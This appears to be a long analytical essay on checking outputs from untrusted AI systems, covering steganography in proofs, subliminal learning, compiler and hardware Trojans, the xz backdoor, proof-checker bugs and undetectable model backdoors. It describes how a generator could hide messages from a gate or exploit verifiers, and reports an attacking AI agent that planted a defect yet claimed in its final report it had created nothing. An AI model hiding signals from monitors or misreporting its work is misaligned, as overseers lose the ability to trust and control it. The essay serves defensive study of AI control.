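In an online discussion of schemes that require a proof with every output, David Manheim objected to worries about hidden messages on the grounds that such messages need a capable receiver. He argued that if an outside system can detect and interpret a message, then the gate, the system that decides which outputs get through, can and should detect it too.

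Manheim's argument is persuasive when the receiver is a stranger with no special knowledge. If any competent reader could extract instructions from a proof, a competent reviewer could do so before the proof is released. Some evidence from training also supports Manheim. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and an AI judge removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even when they come from other model families. But Feng and colleagues later found that people and AI judges can often identify the preference by reading those answers, so the signal that unrelated models picked up was largely one that a careful reader could find.

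The argument assumes that the gate can do whatever the receiver can do, which is false if the receiver has a key. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002) that two parties with a shared secret can hide messages that no warden with realistic computing power can detect. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a 1. She writes an ordinary email and feeds it into a function that uses their secret key and returns 0 or 1. If the result is 1, she sends the email. Otherwise she writes another. On average, she needs two attempts. Bob applies the same function and reads the bit. Every email Alice sends is one she might have written anyway, and the function's results look like coin flips to someone without the key, so even a warden who knows exactly how the method works can't detect the message. A generator could use the same trick with valid proofs if it can produce several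 for each theorem.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the sender can draw fresh, independent samples of normal behaviour. Hopper and colleagues concede that people may be unable to do this, and that a real warden would take advantage. A language model is better suited to it, since anyone who runs one can sample from it repeatedly. It is still unknown whether a model could carry out the whole procedure unaided, which is the question about circuit depth that AISI raises. AISI also cites experiments from 2025 in which models developed ciphers spontaneously, though a cipher that a model invents may be easy to spot.

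It is less clear how an AI would share a key with the receiver. Simmons's sender gives the receiver the key in advance. An AI in a sealed box has had no chance to do this, unless an accomplice planted a key during its training. Two copies of a model could derive a key from their shared weights, but the people who run the gate may also have the weights. They could ask a third copy to decode the message, though this would only help if that copy cooperated.

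A related model can also receive hidden information without a key, as the owl experiments show. Training on the number lists changes the model directly, without any decoding in the usual sense. The gate's operators could train their own copy on each batch of outputs and look for changes, but they would have to know which base model people will later train and what to look for. A change may show up only with certain prompts. Feng and colleagues found that many students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal when asked for one word, yet kept mentioning the teacher's animal in everyday answers. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none, close to the original model's 9%. The student that answered in French would seem normal to anyone who tested it only with men's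 names.

Tools for reading such data directly are improving. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports recovering a teacher's trait from its training data by optimising a prompt, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also tries to put the effects into words. Simple statistics can reveal part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of small models, but in a second family the frequencies accounted for at most 36% of the effect. A gate could detect that some numbers are too common, but it would be harder to work out that the excess means "bear".

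Manheim's argument is weakest for constants like those in Dual_EC_DRBG. The point Q contains no message for an outsider to decode, and the person who benefits is the one who chose it. A gate could detect the backdoor only by finding d, the secret number that relates Q to the generator's other point, P, and a gate that could do that could also break the cryptography it was meant to protect.

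## Compilers, chips and source code that passed inspection with hidden functions

Dual_EC_DRBG's two points were public, so users ran exactly what reviewers had read. Often, though, the product people use is not the thing that was reviewed. Programmers review source code, which a compiler turns into the executable that computers run, and engineers verify a design file, which a factory uses to make the chips that customers receive. Checking the source code or design file is a reason to trust the product only if nothing harmful was introduced in between.

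Most of the well-known examples are demonstrations rather than crimes, and the inspectors in them relied on reading and testing, not on proof.

### A compiler that corrupts its own successors

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic case in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the login command. The login program it produced accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own, even though the command's source code was unchanged.

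Anyone who read the compiler's source would still have seen the trick. But the C compiler is itself written in C, and programmers compile each new version with the existing one. Thompson therefore made the compiler recognise its own source too, and insert both alterations whenever it compiled itself. After compiling this version once, he could delete every trace from the source. The corrupted compiler would then add the alterations back whenever it compiled the clean source.

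Executables can pass on information in this way even when nobody intends harm. Thompson's example is "\v", which stands for a vertical tab in C. To add it, a programmer first writes into the compiler's source that "\v" means character number 11. Once that version is running, the programmer can replace the 11 with "\v", since the running compiler already translates "\v" to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later version of the compiler still contains it.

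Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code, and suggested in the lecture's subtitle that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Necula's proof-carrying code avoids this problem because the consumer checks the machine code that will run, whatever compiler produced it.

Accounts differ on whether anyone detected Thompson's compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that Thompson planted it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes on the lecture, repeats a different account from an online forum, in which a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The colleague then rebuilt it from assembly code, unknowingly stopping the hidden code from copying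 itself. If this is right, a bug in the hidden code exposed it through the compiler's size, which nobody was deliberately checking.

### Compiling the compiler twice

A standard test for accidental errors in a compiler is to compile it with itself, compile it again with the result, and check that the two executables are identical. A compiler corrupted in Thompson's way can pass this test because each generation contains the same hidden code.

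Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler of independent origin. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler, c its executable and t the second compiler. If c is supposed to have come from compiling s with an earlier copy of the same compiler, the method has three steps.

1. Compile s with t, and call the result x.
2. Compile s with x, and call the result y.
3. Compare y with c, bit for bit.

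The bytes of x will normally differ from those of c, since two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. But if t translated s correctly, x behaves as s prescribes. If c is honest, the earlier copy that built it also behaved as s prescribes. Two programs with the same behaviour give the same output for the same input, so when each of them compiles s, the results must match, and y equals c. If c contains a hidden function that s does not, y will lack that function and the comparison will fail. (If an older version with different source built c, the first step compiles that older source instead.)

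The method is practical because it compares files bit by bit, which any computer can do. No general procedure can decide whether two different executables do the same thing.

The argument assumes that t does not contain the same trap. If it did, t would insert the trap into x, x would insert it into y, and the files would match. t can be slow or make mistakes on other programs, as long as it translates this particular source correctly. The compiler under test must also be deterministic, so a time stamp in its output, for example, would complicate the comparison. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt the original compiler and every application of the method to it, including later ones by other people using compilers they choose themselves.

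Wheeler formally proved the method and tried it on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate trap. A mismatch can come from malice, but also from a programming error or an unrecorded difference in the build. A match establishes that the executable corresponds to its source, but someone still has to judge whether the source is harmless.

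### Proving the translation correct

Another remedy is to prove that a compiler never changes what a program does. CompCert, a compiler for a large part of C, comes with such a proof. As Wheeler described it in 2009, its developers wrote most of it in the language of Coq, a proof assistant, and used Coq to prove that the assembly code it generates has the same meaning as the source. The proof doesn't cover programs that perform operations whose behaviour C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

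The proof removes the need to trust the many optimisations in which ordinary compilers make mistakes, but users still have to trust other parts of the process. Coq converts the proved text into a program in another language, OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler turns that program into an executable. A trap like Thompson's in the OCaml compiler could survive, because CompCert's theorem covers the text and not the executable. Users also rely on Coq itself, on the assembler and linker that finish the compilation, and on the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions. If one of those definitions is wrong, the theorem is about a slightly different language or machine.

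CakeML, a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml, closes part of this gap. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, another proof assistant, so their theorem also covers the compiler's own machine code, and no unverified compiler has to translate it. Users must still trust HOL4's small core, the model of the processor, the code that connects programs to the operating system, and the operating system and processor themselves.

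The proof assistants are also compiled programs. Independent proof checkers built with different compilers can reduce the risk from a subverted compiler, as a second compiler does in Wheeler's method. Wheeler also suggests combining the approaches. A verified compiler may lack the optimisations that a commercial product needs, but it can serve as the trusted compiler for testing the product's compiler.

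### Source code written to mislead

Even a perfect compiler will translate a hidden function in the source. The Underhanded C Contest, run by Scott Craver of Binghamton University, invites programmers to write such source. According to *2014 Winners* (Craver, 2015), the goal is code that is as readable and innocent as possible and passes visual inspection by other programmers, but fails at its apparent function. Past tasks included miscounting votes and diverting money from financial transactions.

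The 2015 Underhanded C Contest task concerned the inspection of nuclear warheads. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control organisation, reports in *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* that the winner, Åkesson, wrote a program that could lead an inspector to accept a fake warhead as real. Craver called the code "completely innocent, simple, short and readable". It misbehaved only under realistic conditions that an adversary could arrange.

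The 2008 Underhanded C Contest asked for a program that blacks out part of an image but lets someone recover the hidden part. A faint trace was enough, even a single bit showing which of two words was underneath. Entries earned extra points if the error that caused the leak would look like an honest mistake once found. A reviewer who finds such an error can fix it but learns little about the programmer's intentions.

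Entrants to the contest choose their best idea, and the organisers select the most deceptive programs from those, so the result does not measure how often reviewers miss malicious code in ordinary work. It is still relevant to a hostile generator, which could select its output in the same way. Wheeler points out that automated tools that scan source code for dangerous patterns mostly look for common accidental errors, and that an adversary can run the same tools privately and revise the code until they find nothing.

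### The xz package

A real attack put a backdoor in xz-utils, a set of tools for compressing files on Linux. Andres Freund disclosed it on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). He had noticed that logging in over SSH, the standard method for remote access to a computer, was using a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving warnings. He traced both symptoms to liblzma, the compression library in xz. He first suspected that someone had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, but the official releases turned out to contain the backdoor.

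The project's source repository was public, but part of the backdoor existed only in the packages that the project released for others to build from, including those for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Someone who reviewed the repository and then installed the package had not reviewed that part.

The repository was compromised too, since it held most of the malicious code in disguised form, among the compressed files used to test the library. In a reply on the same mailing list, Patrakov (2024) gave new links to the files that contained this code. One had a name that marked it as deliberately corrupt, so a reviewer had little reason to expect it to make sense.

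Rebuilding the package from the repository and comparing it with the published one, on the same principle as Wheeler's bit-for-bit comparison, would have revealed the extra portion. It would not have identified the test files as harmful, because both versions contained them. To catch those, someone would have had to explain what every file was for or examine what the finished library did when another program loaded it. Freund found the problem by investigating slow logins, which no review of the source would have shown him.

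### Chips that differ from their design

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. Many chip design companies send their layouts to an outside factory, called a foundry, and have limited ways to check what comes back. They can test the finished chips, compare their power use and timing with those of a trusted chip, or strip a few samples layer by layer and photograph them under an electron microscope, which destroys the samples.

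Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, designed hardware Trojans that would evade all of these checks. They left every wire and transistor in place and altered only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a region of silicon conducts, so the circuit was no larger. At the time, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

The main target was a random-number generator based on published descriptions of the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. It produces 128-bit numbers, so an attacker should have a one in 2^128 chance of guessing one. The Trojan fixes most of the generator's internal state, so someone who knows the fixed values has to guess only n bits, where the attacker chooses n. With n = 32, about four billion guesses cover every possibility. This version changes 4 of the 32 transistors in each of 224 storage cells, or 896 transistors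 in total.

The altered generator passed every test in a standard NIST suite for random numbers. Its last step encrypts the internal state, so the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed values. The generator also passed the self-test it runs whenever it is switched on, which compares a 32-bit summary of some outputs with the correct summary. The self-test was meant to catch manufacturing defects, which would produce the correct summary only by chance. But many faulty designs produce it, and an attacker can find one by simulating a few billion candidates.

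In another design, Becker and colleagues changed part of an encryption circuit so that it used more power for certain secret values. The circuit still computed the right results, so comparing inputs with outputs could not expose this Trojan. In simulations, someone who knew what to look for could recover the key from the power use, but the common power-analysis attacks the team tried worked no better than on the original circuit.

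Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) soon refuted the claim that microscopes could not see the changes. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, they built a chip that relied on the same principle and used an electron microscope to distinguish all four relevant combinations of dopants. An inspector has to expose a deeper layer than usual and take up to 16 times as many images of it as of a metal wiring layer. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) still considered this extremely difficult in practice for large modern chips. It also noted that the foundry can alter a circuit added to detect tampering, because the foundry makes that circuit too.

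In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues made a slightly larger change that was harder to detect by testing. They had a working processor manufactured with a Trojan that needs as little as one added gate, a basic unit of logic. The gate gathers a little charge whenever a certain wire switches. In normal use the wire switches rarely and the charge leaks away, but a program written for the purpose can switch the wire fast enough to set off the Trojan, which then gives that program full control of the processor. The added gate measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres, and the team put the Trojan's share of the area at less than 0.08%.

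The Trojan worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered it. The processor drew more than 16,000 microwatts when running the benchmarks, and measurements of that total varied by up to 3 microwatts. The gate used an estimated half a microwatt at most, too little to stand out from that variation. Simulating the design as zeros and ones would not have revealed the Trojan either, because the charge builds up between those two values. The foundry could also add the gate after these checks were finished.

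Yang and colleagues therefore recommended monitoring a chip's behaviour while it runs. Other researchers later proposed R2D2, a detector of this kind for A2. *TroLLoc* (2024), which presents a method for hardening chip layouts against Trojans, cites R2D2 among earlier defences.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022) tested microscope inspection on real chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They replaced a few logic cells with others, then compared images of four chips from successive generations with their design files. They missed some replacements, all on the chip with the smallest features (28 nanometres). In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a team member hoped that machine learning would find the missed ones.

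In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) found every replacement in the same images with a simpler method. They compared the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell, averaged over many copies. But they also found pairs of cells that do different things and look the same, or nearly the same, in those images. Most of these pairs are logical opposites, so one cell outputs 1 where the other outputs 0. All four generations contained such pairs, and the smallest had the most. Using only swaps within these pairs, they designed a backdoor for an open-source processor that the inspection would have missed.

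Their proposed defence is to identify these pairs in advance and keep them out of important designs, so that every swap an attacker could make would be visible. This would make the designs only slightly larger or slower. The defence assumes an attacker who can only exchange standard cells, so it does not cover a foundry that also changes dopants. It also depends on the quality of the images, and better microscopes might distinguish the cells in some of the pairs. Dorschel and colleagues consider practical defence impossible against an attacker with essentially no restrictions.

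### What a proof would have caught

Requiring a proof about the final program would have stopped several of these attacks. Thompson's executable violates a specification that lets the login command admit a user only if the password matches the stored one, so no sound checker would accept a proof that the executable satisfies it. A program that miscounts votes would likewise fail against a correct definition of the count. A hostile author who can make a million private attempts may well get past a tool that only looks for suspicious patterns, but repeated attempts don't help against a sound checker, because no false proof will pass.

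Whether the program that blacks out images can leak data depends on how its specification is worded. Suppose the specification requires every hidden pixel to have the value zero. A program could write some zeros as "0" and others as "000", depending on the original picture. Every hidden pixel would be zero, but the file would still reveal part of what was hidden. A specification that fixed every byte of the output file would prevent this. The xz backdoor is more like the sorting program that leaks data, since the library could compress files correctly and still harm a program that loaded it. In hardware, a proof about the design file does not cover what a foundry did to the chip afterwards.

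These precedents apply to an AI only in part. Thompson's compiler and the malicious foundry controlled a step after the check. An AI that only supplies a program has no such control, provided that people check the exact file they will run, using tools the AI did not make. It would have to hide any harm inside the valid set. That condition fails if the AI also writes the compiler, the build scripts or updates to the proof checker.

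Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that the AI must never write the proof checker is therefore sensible but incomplete. Even the Metamath verifier, which a person can read in full, runs on a Python interpreter, a much larger program that somebody had to compile. Because the verifier is so short, different people can write their own versions in different languages and compare the verdicts. Like Wheeler's method, this relies on diversity and assumes that the versions don't share a flaw. Two checkers written by copies of one model might share one, either by accident or because the copies made the same hidden choice.

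## Proofs, programs and physical designs compared

The danger of the choices an untrusted AI can still make after verification depends on the kind of output. A sorting program with a hidden leak does harm when someone runs it, while a hidden message in a proof does nothing as long as nobody reads it. Most of the difference comes from whether people can throw the output away once the verifier has accepted it, how much of its behaviour the specification covers, and what it acts on when people use it.

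### Proofs

A theorem is useful without its proof. People can write the statement themselves, have a machine check the AI's proof, and delete the proof unread. If it passes, they know the statement is true, but they never see the AI's wording, order of steps or choice of lemmas. This way, nobody would have read the threat that Christiano's genie hid in its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People learn only whether the proof passed, which is at most one bit, and some proposals restrict an AI to such answers.

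But people often want to keep the proof. Unless it is too long to read, mathematicians read it to learn why the theorem holds, which exposes them to whatever the generator put there. They also reuse its new definitions and lemmas, which may end up in a shared library where later authors import them by name. A lemma called "encryption_is_secure" may state something much weaker than its name suggests. Some proofs also contain programs. A constructive proof that every list has a sorted version includes a method for sorting, which Coq can extract as code. If someone runs that code, the AI that wrote the proof has also chosen which of the many correct sorting programs they run.

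Deleting the proof doesn't help if the theorem isn't the one people intended. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives the example of Sundance, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Sundance ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. When an input's only contradiction involved a withdrawn condition, it reported that the conditions were contradictory and supplied a proof. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was a valid refutation of the problem with the withdrawn condition still included.

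A hostile proof can also do damage before anyone deletes it, by attacking the checker. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to a security notice hosted by Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel (the core program that checks proofs) and the independent checker Nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

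Separately written checkers can fail on the same proof even if they don't share a bug. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July note that, as Kumar had demonstrated, a single proof can exploit one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in the other checker. Two checkers with different rare bugs are very unlikely to both fail on an ordinary proof, but a generator with information about both bugs can write a proof that triggers them.

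AI models can now help attackers find such bugs. The Lean (2026) notes of 22 July credit Patrick Hulin, assisted by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a different kernel bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another false proof, which came from work with GPT-5.6. The proof used an option that lets Lean run compiled code and trust the result. For one text-cutting function, the compiled code returned the whole text where the logical definition returned an empty one. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything follows. The kernel was not at fault, and a careful user would have noticed the reliance on compiled code in Lean's list of the theorem's assumptions.

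These were faults in the checking software, which its developers can fix. The faults don't change the basic advantage of proofs, but they mean that people should run the checker on an isolated machine, where a hostile file can do little more than pass the check.

Sometimes people have to keep the proof for legal reasons. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that an AI attach a machine-checkable proof to answers such as tax calculations. The recipient records a commitment to the answer and the proof in a permanent ledger before acting, and reveals the proof only in an audit. The answer itself affects the world, so the AI's freedom in choosing it matters most. If the tax rules and the signed documents determine a single amount, the AI has no choice about the answer. Avni and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover free-form prose, the authenticity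 of the documents or the correctness of the specification.

### What a correct result leaves open in a program

People can't discard a program after checking it, because they want to run it. When it runs, its unchecked properties take effect, and even one that seems minor, such as running time, can do damage.

Suppose an AI writes a function that compares a typed password with the stored one, and proves that it returns "yes" exactly when they match. The function could stop at the first wrong letter or always continue to the end, and both versions would satisfy the specification. But an attacker who can precisely time the first version learns how many letters at the start of a guess are right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the search from 26^8 possibilities, about 209 billion, to at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses.

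One way to cover more behaviour is to add a *frame condition*, which lists what a program may change and requires everything else to stay as it was. Take a bank program that transfers an amount m from account a to account b. Writing balance′ for the balances afterwards, the specification requires

balance′(a) = balance(a) − m and balance′(b) = balance(b) + m.

A program that also moves a penny from every other customer into account c satisfies both equations. The frame condition

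balance′(z) = balance(z) for every account z other than a and b

rules it out. In Dafny, programmers write such conditions as "modifies" clauses, and the verifier rejects code that changes any existing object outside the list.

Whoever writes a frame condition doesn't need to have thought of stolen pennies, which is a great advantage over forbidding harmful changes one at a time. However, "everything else" covers only what is in the verifier's model of the program. If that model contains only the table of balances, the program can still use the network. The condition also restricts changes but not reading, so the program could look up another customer's balance and encode it in a field it is allowed to write, such as a payment reference.

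*Noninterference* is a requirement aimed at leaks. Divide a program's inputs into a secret part h and a public part l, and let O(h, l) be everything an outsider can observe when the program runs. The program satisfies noninterference if

O(h1, l) = O(h2, l) for all h1, h2 and l.

In other words, for a given public input, changing the secrets never changes what outsiders see, so the program reveals zero bits about h. The leaking sorter fails this test if O includes network traffic, because different customer lists produce different messages. The definition compares pairs of runs, so watching a single run can't establish a violation. Verification tools either track secret data through the code or prove a statement about two copies of the program running side by side.

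Many useful programs can't satisfy the strict definition of noninterference. A login page has to reveal whether the password was right, so someone must write down which exceptions to allow. If O leaves out running time, the definition doesn't rule out leaks through timing. Noninterference also protects only the user's secrets and doesn't limit what else the generator can make the program send. A program passes even if it sends the same coded message to a stranger every time it runs, because the message doesn't depend on h.

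### Faults in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers, and found 16. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. Eleven were in or around the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

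One of the specification bugs resembles the problem of the leftover choice. When a client gets no reply, it resends its request, and the server should not carry out the same withdrawal twice. IronFleet, one of the systems, recognised repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not understand the guarantee to include this feature. The valid set therefore contained both programs, and users had the better one because the developers chose to write it.

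Verified code can also fail in ways its proof does not cover. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code crashed the server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function called itself once for every missing request and ran out of memory, which the proof did not model.

AI-written software shows a similar pattern. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean. One of its main theorems shows that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent attacked the library, after the theorems had been removed so that the agent wouldn't assume the code was safe. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, tools that feed a program many malformed inputs, for about 19 hours. In about 105 million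 runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code.

They did find a crash in the unverified code that reads archive files. The code used the size stated in an archive without checking it, so a 156-byte file could make the program try to reserve more memory than the machine had. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. For n = 2^64 − 1, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program may then write far more than 23 bytes into that space.

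These bugs were mistakes, but the compression theorem also allows deliberate choices. A "compressor" that returns its input unchanged, paired with a decompressor that does the same, would satisfy the theorem on its own. Common compression formats also allow many encodings of the same data, and a compressor could hide a message by choosing among them.

Researchers and developers sometimes disagree about whether a fault lies inside or outside the proof. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, lists 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries known for their proofs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi places the other four, including a wrong constant, in the verified specifications and proofs. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, quotes the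 developer's reply of February 2026 that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Kobeissi continued to revise the paper until June. The disagreement may partly be about words, since code can match a specification that contains a wrong constant. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL*, an older library with 135,000 lines of generated code.

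The AI agents that produced the proved checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* also tested their own work, but those tests were poor evidence of its correctness. Six independent reviews examined one component, a formal account of the language a verifier uses to query a solver. Four of them found serious errors, although the agents' validator had reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, two trusted programs split a crafted name differently, and a false claim passed both validation and certification.

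The project then planted defects. Its proved checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools around them let several defects through. One tool prevented agents from changing a frozen specification in an editor but not from a command line. A planted change to the unverified function that prints the verdict let the checker print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. An AI agent instructed to attack the system had invented this change, but claimed in its final report that it had created nothing.

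The project fixed these gaps, but it describes a backdoor that such fixes would not stop. The specification requires only that whatever the checker accepts is correct. A checker could meet this requirement and still reject valid proofs when it sees a hidden trigger, or copy its input to an extra output channel. Nobody built either version, since the argument follows from the wording of the theorem. A stronger theorem could require the checker to accept all valid proofs, and a separate argument could address side channels, but someone has to read the specification and notice that these are missing. The project used mostly one AI model for both writing and reviewing, so the reviewers may miss the same problems as the writers.

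### Limiting actions whatever the AI chooses

Sandboxing is an alternative to listing everything a program must not do. The operating system runs the program without access to, say, the network or most of the disk. This works for any program, including one with no specification, and would stop the leaking sorter from reaching a stranger's server. But a sandbox depends on a large operating system that nobody has fully verified. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly ten years and let programs gain privileges they shouldn't have.

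Moon and Varshney place a layer with proven properties between an AI agent and the outside world. The agent can only request actions from a fixed list of types, and the layer either carries out or refuses each request. They model the AI as a procedure that may return any value of the permitted type, so their proof must hold for every possible sequence of requests, however capable or hostile the AI is.

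An abstract model of the layer obeys the safety policy for every sequence of requests, and each step of the actual design corresponds to a step of the model with the same request and a matching effect. By induction, every history of the design matches a history of the model, so the design obeys the policy too. Moon and Varshney applied this argument to PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents. The policy there lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps.

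This approach doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's individual choices, because the proof covers all of them. The protection depends on which actions are on the list. An interface that offers a general command line allows nearly everything through one approved action. Even with a narrow interface, the layer doesn't check content, so an agent with access to email can write anything to its recipients. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the scope of their proof.

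The proof also assumes that every external effect goes through the layer. It excludes timing, side channels, hardware faults and bugs in the software underneath, so Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox as well. The policy can also be empty. They had language models write the specifications from a template. When the template had no suitable place for what an agent did, a model that could see the agent's code left a field blank. The safety condition was then true of an empty record, and it passed the verifier and all three of the project's quality tests.

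### Physical designs

A proof about a bridge, a drug or a machine has the form "if the world behaves like model M, the design has property P". A checker can confirm that P follows from M, but not that the world behaves like M. Engineers designed the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge to withstand the steady pressure of much stronger winds than the one that destroyed it in 1940. That wind made the deck twist, which their calculations did not include. A machine-checked version of the same calculations would have been valid but still omitted the twisting.

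For materials, the model may leave out effects that nobody knows about. Around 1930, chemists looked for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, since the existing ones killed people when they leaked. Chlorofluorocarbons met these requirements. Their stability made them safe in a kitchen but also let them reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Researchers recognised the danger only in 1974. A frame condition would not have helped, because nobody's model of a refrigerator included the ozone layer.

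A specification can easily overlook by-products. If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and the specification requires 99.9% purity, up to 10 tonnes of other substances can leave with it. The specification would have to restrict these impurities separately, as well as the plant's waste. People may also use a design for other purposes. An efficient centrifuge for separating medical isotopes may, with changes, be suitable for enriching uranium. A proof about its performance in a hospital's supply chain doesn't address that use.

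An untrusted generator makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose the model is badly wrong about one valid design in a million. As with the elliptic curves, someone who chooses a design for ordinary reasons will probably never encounter such an error, but a generator that searches millions of designs may find one if it understands the physics better than the people who built the model. Even without malice, a generator that looks for the best performance under the model will favour designs that the model overrates.

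Physical designs have the advantage that people can build a prototype and learn from it even if their model is wrong. Factories also take time to build, whereas a program can spread to millions of computers in a day. Prototypes are best at revealing failures that appear quickly and under ordinary conditions. They would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, and a hostile designer would try to avoid early symptoms.

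Models of familiar structures have a long record, and the remaining uncertainty may be small. It is much greater for new molecules and organisms. The proof that Tegmark and Omohundro would require for a DNA synthesiser could show that the machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, but not what a new sequence will do in a human body, because no model of the body is good enough.

Deleting the design file after building the object achieves little, because the object remains and may be hard to recall, as a released gas or organism is. Even a perfect design doesn't guarantee the right object, since a factory can add hidden changes.

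### Trained models

People may also ask an AI to produce another AI, such as a small document classifier. This model is a program, but its specification is usually much weaker than those above. For example, nobody can formally define a "good loan applicant", so the buyer of a loan-screening model tests it on sample cases and accepts it if it gets enough right.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly verification can fail. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested sum.

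One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures. The company adds a routine to the model that treats certain low-order digits of an application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model reverses its normal answer. The company has the signing key, so it can work out the right digits for any customer. Someone who can only submit applications and see the answers has no practical way to find one where the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. The altered model therefore tests as well as the original. The researchers also show that such a backdoor can survive further training by the bank.

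An engineer who opens the model might still recognise the signature routine. To hide a backdoor even from that engineer, Goldwasser and colleagues used a training method called random Fourier features, which starts from a large set of random numbers. The company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers from a secretly chosen distribution. If a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

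The bank could defeat this by choosing the random numbers itself and demanding a proof that the company used them correctly. But this defense requires the bank to know which training method it wants, so it doesn't help a customer who is paying for the company's expertise and not just its computers.

The proofs that such a backdoor can escape full inspection covered only random Fourier features and a simple network with one hidden layer, so they don't establish that every kind of model can hide one. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers, again under a hardness assumption. For language models, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the existing constructions with strong guarantees as "far from practical". The guarantees also apply to specially constructed backdoors, not to those planted by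 corrupting the training data, which Goldwasser and colleagues thought were probably detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title.

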